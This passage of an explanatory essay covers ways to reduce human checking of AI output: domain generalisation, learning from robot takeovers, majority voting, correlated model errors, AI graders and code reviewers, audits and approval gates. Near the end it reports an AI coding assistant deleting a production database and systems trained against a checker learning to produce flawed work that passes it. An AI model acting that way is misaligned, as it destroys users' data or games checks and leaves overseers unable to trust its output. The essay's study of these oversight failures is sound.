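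Vara says its monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if performance signals move outside set limits. Vara also expects no screening programme to adopt autonomous reading immediately, because national guidelines must allow it first.

Accuracy figures can mislead programmes that are considering letting software clear scans unread. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a cancer found at screening or in the next two years. Software that cleared 60% of scans at random would therefore be right more than 99% of the time and would leave 60% of the cancers unread. A programme needs to know what share of all cancers is in the scans the software clears.

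It also needs to know how many of its own patients' scans the software would clear. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of similar software for chest X-rays, found that the share of scans cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% between studies, largely because some tested ordinary populations and others tested groups with more disease. Neither Vara's announcement nor its longer post gives the share of mammograms its software clears or the number of cancers among them.

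## Making the system fail less often

Handing doubtful cases to a person stops some errors, but the system still makes as many as before. If it made fewer, people would also have fewer cases to handle. To reduce errors, developers can train the system on more varied data, train it on cases where people had to step in, or have it do each step several times and compare the answers.

### Training on more varied data

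Most developers now start from a network already trained, or "pretrained", on a huge collection of web images or text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled cases from the job. A pretrained network has already processed many kinds of lighting, layout and wording, so fewer conditions are new to it. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of software that labels every part of an image, describes how pretraining changed the research. Researchers used to look for ways to learn general features from the job's own data, but now they try to preserve what the network learned in pretraining, which careless fine-tuning can overwrite.

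Training on data from many sites makes shortcuts less useful, although pooling the data can also create new ones, as it did for the pneumonia networks. Each extra site requires another data agreement and more labelling.

Augmentation adds altered copies of training cases, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured images. It takes very little effort but covers only the changes a developer thinks to simulate.

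Adaptation adjusts the system to a new site after installation. For example, software can recalculate the average brightness it expects, so that images from a darker scanner no longer look unusual. This needs no labels, but *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) concludes that researchers still need to work out when unlabelled data help. Unlabelled data can't help if the right answers differ between sites. For example, unlabelled records can't reveal that two hospitals define sepsis differently.

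### Special methods and ordinary training

Researchers have also invented many training methods meant to prepare a system for sites it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each time holding back one type of image for the test. With a modern network and data augmentation, ordinary training did about as well as the best of the eight methods. On one collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best published result.

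Part of the explanation is that earlier papers often didn't say how they had chosen their settings, and some may have used the test data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a fairer method, holding out each training site in turn and keeping the settings that do best on the held-out sites. A buyer can ask a vendor for those held-out results. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that arise in real use, such as a change of hospital, and ordinary training proved hard to beat there too.

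Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for systems that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks. The table shows average accuracy, and its last column is for networks trained on data from the test conditions.

| Task | What changes in the test | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the test conditions |
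|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising kitchen actions | The kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Recognising other actions | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Diagnosing motor faults | How the motor is running | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judging sentiment | The source of the clips | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal and note that no method was best everywhere. The best one for kitchens came last for motor faults. Their summary is a little harsh, because MOOSA, a method that also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from its own inputs, had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training sources. The improvement ranged from 1 to 8 percentage points. But networks trained on the test conditions beat MOOSA by another 6 to 23 points. A buyer who can collect labelled cases at its own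 site will probably gain more from them than from a more sophisticated training method.

Vendors increasingly sell this kind of fine-tuning as a service. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes AI models for robots, lets customers upload data from their own tasks and fine-tune its models on that data, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

Dong and colleagues used fairly small networks. For large pretrained ones, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) cites earlier work in which many special methods failed to beat ordinary training consistently, while combining several models often helped substantially. More varied data can help more than either approach. The robot maker Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of trials tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes.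 *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Both numbers come from the company. A robot that fails 44% of the time still needs someone at home with it.

It's also hard to tell whether a test is new to a model trained on much of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that leaked test data often compromise such evaluations, and finds that existing fine-tuning methods do significantly worse on harder tests. The same doubt applies to robots. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a model that folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person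 coached it through the steps. The company presented the air fryer task as a new combination of known skills, but The Decoder found a training video in which another robot puts a bottle into an air fryer. The company concedes that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to the model.

The clearest sign that broader training isn't helping is that the vendor's scores rise with each release while results on the buyer's private cases stay flat. Another sign is that failures keep clustering at one site or on one camera. Every method that Dong and colleagues tested did much worse when an input was noisy or missing, so a buyer should try the system with a blurred camera or a dead microphone. Some methods also made confidence scores worse at identifying errors even though accuracy rose, which would make a referral cutoff set on the old version unreliable. After any adaptation, the buyer should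 rerun a fixed set of old cases, because a system that improves on the new scanner can get worse on the old one.

### Why copying an expert lets errors grow

Developers usually train systems that act in many steps, such as robots, by recording an expert and having the system copy what the expert did in each situation. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same source, but here the system's own actions determine what it encounters next. Suppose a car trained to copy a good driver drifts slightly towards the kerb. The driver was never in that position, so the recordings don't show how to steer back, and the car steers badly and drifts further.

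Suppose a system has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from its first error. The probability that step *t* goes right is the probability that no error has occurred by then, 0.99*ᵗ*. Over 100 steps, about 37 go wrong on average. If the system recovered immediately after each error, only one would go wrong on average.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which became the standard remedy. It collects examples from the situations the system itself gets into.

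1. Train the system on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let it do the job, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After a few rounds, the data include examples of how to recover from the system's own mistakes. DAgger did better than earlier approaches at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In the Mario test, a near-perfect planning program supplied the labels, which made labelling easy. A person would find labelling tedious, and it's hard to say exactly how a robot arm should move when you aren't controlling it.

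### Learning from takeovers

In a later version, human-gated DAgger, the expert watches the robot and takes control when it gets into trouble. The robot then learns from the recorded correction. This suits a firm whose staff already take over from its machines, because those interventions also produce training data.

Robots can also learn more per minute from corrections than from further demonstrations. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), operators corrected robots on seven tasks, and software decided when to hand control back. After two rounds, the average success rate had risen by 49.1 percentage points. These robots outperformed others trained on additional full demonstrations, with about 74% less recorded control time. Recorded control time excludes the time operators spend watching for something to go wrong.

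People don't always correct robots well. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) makes a similar point about humanoid robots, which are difficult to control remotely. It cites work in which a mismatch between the robot's hand position and the operator's caused a sudden jump when the operator took over, and the robot performed worse afterwards. A training method that treats every correction as perfect will therefore also copy people's mistakes.

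### Practice at Physical Intelligence

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, combined human takeovers with the robots' own attempts. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a separate network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. Software then uses the predictions to label each action as good or bad, according to whether it brought success closer than expected. The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions, along with their labels, and in use it receives an instruction to produce good ones.

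The robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. On espresso and mixed laundry, this training more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. At 90%, a robot that attempted a double espresso every 200 seconds (the time limit in the tests) would still fail about 23 times in 13 hours.

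The box task took two rounds of training, each with 600 attempts by the robots alone and 360 in which an expert intervened. With attempts limited to 10 minutes, each round took up to 160 robot-hours. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second, so a firm that stopped after one round would have concluded that the method didn't work. Folding T-shirts and shorts took less effort. Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised completions per hour by 50%.

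People still had to judge the outcomes, intervene and reset the scene between attempts. The method also labels every human correction as good, which Amin and colleagues say is reasonable if experts always correct well. The results in *Q-OIL* suggest they often don't, although its participants may have been less skilled than a company's full-time operators.

According to The Decoder, the company says that π0.7, a single general model, now matches the separately trained versions on laundry, espresso and boxes. If the same is true elsewhere, a buyer may not have to pay for this kind of practice on every task.

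### A fleet of 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether robots can keep improving without further corrections. The team trained two-armed robots on five tasks, first with demonstrations and then with takeovers, which raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. The robots then learned from their own successful attempts. When a robot failed, software searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure and gave those moments more weight in training.

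| Task | Robots in training | Success after takeovers | Success after learning from own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The final average was 97.3%. Six people who did the same tasks by remote control averaged 80.6%, almost the same as the robots after takeover training. That may be a coincidence, but a robot that copies its operators might not get much better than they are.

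The two test robots had supplied no training data, which makes the results more convincing, but they were the same model as the training robots and did the same tasks. Each figure comes from 120 trials. Two failures in 120 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, so they don't show that the robots can work unsupervised.

The human work had also changed more than it had shrunk. The 96-robot run took 660 robot-hours and produced 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. Operators gave no corrections, but they watched for safety, marked each attempt as a success or failure, and reset the scene. If marking and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, that rate would keep 12 people busy. In real packaging work, a conveyor might bring the next box, and a scale or camera might check the result. A firm that can't automate resetting and checking will save much less than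 the absence of corrections suggests.

### When fewer takeovers mean little

In *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight attempts at drawing a mahjong tile in the first round of training and in none of seven by the fourth, though seven attempts without a takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 35%. Across several tasks, DAgger raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. In a later 14-minute session with four stations running at once, a person was in control for 11% of the total station time.

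Takeovers can also become rarer because operators are tired, trust the robot too much or have too many machines to watch. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that fewer interventions don't necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase. Takeovers can hide failures too. In *Mulligan* (2026), robots and their operators together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts on three tasks, even though the robots' own success rate was low at first. This suits a firm that wants useful work from a robot while it learns, but counting only finished jobs would have made the robots look nearly perfect from the start.

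A firm therefore needs to test the system regularly without human help, on tasks where failure does little harm. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), recommends reporting success, completion time, recovery from failure, interventions and safety incidents together. It also notes that developers who retrain in batches can test each new version before release, which is harder if the robot learns continuously.

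If operators keep making the same correction after each retraining, the robot isn't learning from it. A drop in performance on machines that supplied no data suggests the system has learned the specifics of one workstation or one operator's habits. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, takeover training on a single robot sometimes led to lower success rates on the three harder tasks than training on demonstrations alone. Adding robots helped at first, but the gains levelled off on two of those tasks and reversed on stool assembly, possibly because the operators couldn't keep up. Learning from the robots' own attempts also needed enough data. With only eight robots, it made performance worse on stool assembly and phone packing.

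### Voting on each step

A firm can also reduce errors without retraining by running the system several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose three independent runs are each right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the three runs always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, even though the firm pays three times as much.

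Most real votes fall somewhere between these extremes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of *N* is worth when the correlation between them is *ρ*:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If voters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 15 votes are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also concludes that adding voters stops helping if their errors stay correlated. If all the votes come from one model, voting can remove its occasional slips but can't correct it on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

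Voting has worked well in mathematics. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a study in which voting raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers split the vote and the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. The same paper cites evidence that the gain shrinks as the model gets better.

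*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the opposite for legal questions. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

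### A million moves without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand errors.

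Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each move to a separate call of the model, which received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The software kept collecting votes on that move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability:

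1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

The table applies this formula to votes that are right 99.9% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of a perfect million-move run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes and completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer jobs need few extra votes per step. But each step still needs at least three calls, or over three million for the whole puzzle.

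Voting alone might not have been enough. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The software therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and requested new ones. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected if errors were independent. Filtering reduced these shared errors but didn't remove them, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

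The puzzle is close to ideal for this method. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step has one correct move, software can compare answers exactly, and a short description of the disks is enough input for the next call. Because they knew the solution, they could also measure the model's accuracy on sample moves in advance. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, so the result is evidence about the method but not a reason to use it on such puzzles.

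Open-ended work has few of these properties. Someone has to work out how to split a market report into steps, and two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. If the plan is wrong, the report will be useless even if every vote on every step is right. Meyerson and colleagues leave planning to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

Many office jobs include steps suited to voting. The refund company could use it to read the account number, match the amount to an invoice and check the purchase date. Voting won't help if every call misreads the refund policy in the same way. Where it works, even several runs of a model cost far less than an expert's review, according to OpenAI's estimates for office work.

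A firm can test for shared errors by having the system do steps with known answers twice each. At a 2% error rate, independent errors would make both answers wrong on about 4 steps in 10,000. If both are wrong on 100 in 10,000, the correlation is about 0.5, and extra votes will add almost nothing. Voting is also failing if it does no better than the best single model, or if the votes are often unanimous when the answer is wrong. If the steps pass their tests but whole jobs still fail, more votes won't help, because the problem is in how the firm has split the work or put it back together.

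## Making each check cheaper

Some errors remain after better training and voting, so a person or another program still has to look for them. As the break-even formula showed, once most outputs are acceptable, a firm usually saves more by shortening each check than by reducing errors further.

### Why a program is easier to check than a legal memo

A sudoku can take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. A program with a full set of tests is also quick to check, because a computer runs a thousand tests in seconds and the reviewer doesn't have to know how the program works to see that it passed.

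A reader of a legal memo on whether a client can end a lease early can quickly confirm that a cited case exists. But to confirm that the memo hasn't overlooked a later case that changes the answer, a lawyer has to search the case law again, which is most of the work of writing the memo. Unlike the sudoku grid, the memo doesn't contain everything needed to judge it, because its worst error may be an omission. Radiologists have the same problem when they confirm that a scan is clean.

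Some kinds of work are also easier for language models to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. It measured how much more accurate the solutions accepted by a checker were than the full set. This gain was consistently higher for mathematical and logical tasks, probably because a model can check a calculation by working through it, but can check a fact only if it has already learned it.

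Many jobs contain both kinds of work. Software can confirm that the memo's citations exist and its quotations match their sources, which leaves the lawyer more time to look for what is missing.

### Automatic tests and formal proofs

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests take work to write but almost none to rerun on each new version. They cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify, which is why the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

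A formal proof can cover every possible input. For example, the refund company could state in a logical language that a refund never exceeds the purchase price. The AI then writes the program along with a proof that it has this property. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. But a person still has to read the stated property. If it doesn't rule out paying the same refund twice, the program may pay twice and the proof will still be valid. Few office jobs have rules that anyone could state this exactly.

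A firm can save more labour by having AI write the tests, but the tests may copy the program's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests generated after faulty code caught only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests generated independently. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, cites industry reports of AI-written tests that look adequate but miss real bugs. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from tests that Claude wrote for a private program during its development. A firm can check the AI-written tests for its own code by planting bugs and counting how many make a test fail. It should also have the tests written from the requirements, before the code exists.

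Written requirements help AI reviewers too. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed five short functions with one planted bug each. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, it found all five in every run. In later experiments, where the bugs were harder to recognise without knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function calculated rates by the wrong method, and all five reviews of it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct. Five functions are a very small sample, but the result is plausible because a reviewer can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down.

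### Screening 1,000 outputs

When no exact test exists, a second model can review the first one's work and send suspicious outputs to a person. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. A checker that finds 80% of errors flags 40 of the 50. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 good outputs, that adds 95. A person therefore reads 135 outputs instead of 1,000, and 10 errors get through.

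About 30% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs, so the reviewer should find it easier to stay attentive. If the reviewer still misses a tenth of the flagged errors, another 4 get through.

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose instead that it never catches errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares, but still catches 80% of the others.

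| Errors the checker shares | Outputs sent to a person | Errors let through | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 135 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 20 of 50 | 119 | 26 | 3.0% |
| 40 of 50 | 103 | 42 | 4.7% |
| 50 of 50 | 95 | 50 | 5.5% |

The person's workload falls as the checker gets worse, so a manager who tracks only the number of flags would think the system had improved. In the last row, the accepted outputs are slightly worse than the unchecked ones because the checker removed only good work.

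A second checker has the same weakness. If it is as good as the first and its misses are independent of the first's, only 2 errors get past both, though the person has to read nearly 230 outputs. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 6 errors get through. If both checkers miss the same errors, all 10 get through.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model that judges others by its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. The judges in the study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

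*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

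*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that this agreement depends partly on how tempting the questions' wrong options are. Newer models working as checkers also seem to differ more than these figures suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models judge whether agents' work met written criteria. Their mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the share of a pair's mistakes that both models made, two independent checkers that were each wrong a fifth of the time would overlap by 11%, so the models may share some blind spots, but far from all of them.

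Using a different model as the checker seems worthwhile. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of another model family. The stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), picking answers by agreement among different models worked better than having a single model check its own candidates. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models were wrong on 6 of 46 questions.

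In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an Anthropic model. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Pairing one such review with one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because its results might have been edited.

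### How well AI graders agree with experts

For *GDPval*, OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 that compares two pieces of office work and picks the better one or calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the grader full credit when it agreed with an expert and half credit when only the grader or only the expert called a tie. By this measure, the grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

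The five-point gap understates the difference between the grader and an expert. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, and this one gets about three-quarters as far above that floor as a second expert does. It also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models favour their own outputs. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader has no internet access, can run only Python and struggles with sounds other than speech. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. The agreement figure measures preference between two pieces of work, so it doesn't show what share of errors the grader would find.

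Other machine graders show a similar level of agreement with humans. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a correlation of 0.54 between machine and human scores, close to the agreement among human graders, but the machine's scores were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. Experts rated 96% of the machine's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but having seen those scores first may have influenced them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but the test used only ten pairs of reports.

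A firm can correct for a lenient automated grader by raising the pass mark. It can set the new mark using outputs that its experts have scored without seeing the grader's verdict. But a higher pass mark won't help if the grader ranks bad work above good.

### AI code review in working teams

Atlassian, an Australian software company, used an AI code reviewer in over 1,900 of its own projects for a year. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer wrote more than 54,000 comments. In a sample week in July 2025, 38.7% of its comments led developers to change the code, compared with 44.45% of human comments.

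| | Without AI comments | With AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 42,981 | 43,633 |
| Median time to completion | 20.7 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Human comments per pull request | 4.45 | 2.87 |

Atlassian didn't assign the comments at random, so the two groups may contain different kinds of change. Completion times and the number of human comments also fell after the company introduced the tool widely, which makes a real effect more plausible. But fewer human comments could mean that reviewers had less work to do or that they read less carefully, and Tantithamthavorn and colleagues don't report how many defects reached customers. Nearly all of the researchers work for Atlassian, which makes the tool.

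In a separate test, the tool made a comment similar to a human reviewer's on only 7% of past pull requests. Its comments are mostly about other things, so it would be a poor replacement for a human reviewer, even though many of the comments are useful.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports the opposite result for speed at another company, where the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced AI review. Most developers noticed a minor improvement in quality, but the AI also produced faulty reviews and irrelevant comments. Neither study measured the hours people actually worked.

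*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI tools in open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates aren't comparable with Atlassian's, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112, the developer had made the choice deliberately, often because of information the tool didn't have, and in 67 the tool was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved.

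How a reviewer reports a problem also affects how quickly a person can check it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input that produced the wrong result. A person can rerun that input in seconds. But another 163 reviews included a specific concern about how the code worked and still accepted the change. A firm should therefore send a person every output whose review includes a concern, even if the review accepts it.

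Machine reviewers can also do checks that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessing AI reviews of research papers were impressed that the models had read the papers' code, which one scientist rarely did because it took too long. These checks improve quality but don't save labour, because someone has to follow up the findings. According to *Vibe Coding*, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed over a hundred problems that AI tools found. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, warned that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

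### Showing sources and doubtful passages

A system can make its work easier to check by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. Someone checking a legal memo can then compare a sentence with the cited paragraph instead of searching a 60-page judgment.

Source documents help machine checkers too. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), model judges given the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, while judges without it reached at most 0.587. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good outputs a checker passes and the share of bad ones it catches, so guessing scores 0.5 and the checker in the worked example scores 0.85. In another of the paper's comparisons, the worst judge with the source had a higher F1 (0.336) than the best judge without it (0.217). A firm should therefore give its checker the source documents before paying for a stronger model.

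Links don't show what has been left out, and a real source may not support the claim attached to it. Software can confirm that a quotation is exact, but a person still has to judge whether it is relevant.

A system can also highlight the passages most likely to need attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that highlights sections of a code file based on the kinds of concern reviewers have acted on. People may stop reading the rest, as many readers of mammograms seem to have done when software left a cancer unmarked. A firm can test for this by planting errors inside and outside the highlighted passages and comparing the catch rates.

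### How large an audit has to be

An audit of accepted outputs can reveal errors that the checker misses. The calculation behind the rule of three also gives the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains at least one error when a share *e* of all outputs is wrong:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Error rate | Chance that 100 audits find an error | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
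| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Detecting a rise in the error rate takes more audits than finding one error. Suppose a firm tolerates a 1% error rate and wants to know if it has doubled. It could audit 1,000 outputs and investigate if it finds 16 or more errors. This rule would give a false alarm about 5% of the time if the rate were still 1%, and would detect a rise to 2% about 84% of the time.

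In the worked example, auditing 100 accepted outputs would find 1.2 errors on average if the checker had no shared blind spots and 4.7 if it shared 40 of the 50 errors. The total human work would be 235 readings instead of 1,000. The auditors must choose outputs at random and shouldn't see the checker's reasoning, which could lead them to the same mistake. A firm can sample more heavily from types of work where errors do more harm, but it has to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

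An audit works best for frequent errors that someone can still put right, not for the refund agent's rare leaks of bank details.

### Asking permission only for what cannot be undone

If a person can easily reverse an action, the system can take it without waiting for approval, and a later check can find any mistake. The firm then needs advance approval only for the remaining actions. Suppose the refund agent takes 20 actions per refund, or 20,000 a day, most of them looking up orders and drafting letters. If only 50 of those 20,000 can't be undone, a person approves 50 actions a day instead of 20,000.

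The firm can shorten that list by making more actions reversible. It can hold payments overnight, keep deleted records for a month and have a coding agent work on a copy of the database. The Replit assistant deleted a production database, which an agent with access only to a copy can't do.

Ordinary software should enforce the list, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether a step is reversible. For example, the agent's account might be unable to delete records until a person grants permission. The approver should see the exact action and its consequences, such as which account will receive how much money, because a summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

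The weakness is that many actions are only partly reversible. The company can correct a wrong letter, but only after the customer has read it, and a thousand small overpayments may cost more to recover than they are worth. Daily limits on the number and total value of actions help contain such errors. If the list of actions that need approval grows too long, people will approve them without looking, for the same reasons that attention falls in other kinds of checking.

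### When outputs are selected to pass

Critics of automatic checking argue that any fixed checker becomes less useful over time because the system adapts to it, which can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the system always gets a certain job wrong, and the checker has an 80% chance of catching each attempt. If the system is allowed five attempts, the chance that a wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With two attempts, it is 36%. A firm should therefore allow few retries before sending the job to a person.

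Training makes the problem worse. A system rewarded for passing the checker learns to do better work, but it also learns to produce flawed work that the checker wrongly accepts. Atlassian's tool has a filter trained to predict which comments will lead to a code change. The filter removes vague comments, but it could also favour trivial suggestions that are quick to apply over comments about serious problems that take a week to fix.

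The best protection is to keep a second check that includes human audits and whose results are never used in training. If more outputs pass the first checker but audits don't find a lower error rate among those that pass, the firm can no longer rely on that checker. Exact tests and proofs are harder to satisfy by accident than a model's judgment, but they also miss whatever the specification leaves out.

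### When people lose sight of the work

The other half of the objection is that people who see only flagged fragments lose the context they need to judge them. *From Code Review to Code Critique* cites earlier research that found spreading knowledge through a team to be as important a result of code review as catching defects. A programmer who has read none of last month's changes will struggle to recognise a new change that conflicts with them.

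*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of this in public AI research projects on GitHub. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as evidence of automation increased. People also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor. The paper calls the fall in comments suggestive, which seems right, since AI may write longer code that needs fewer comments per line.

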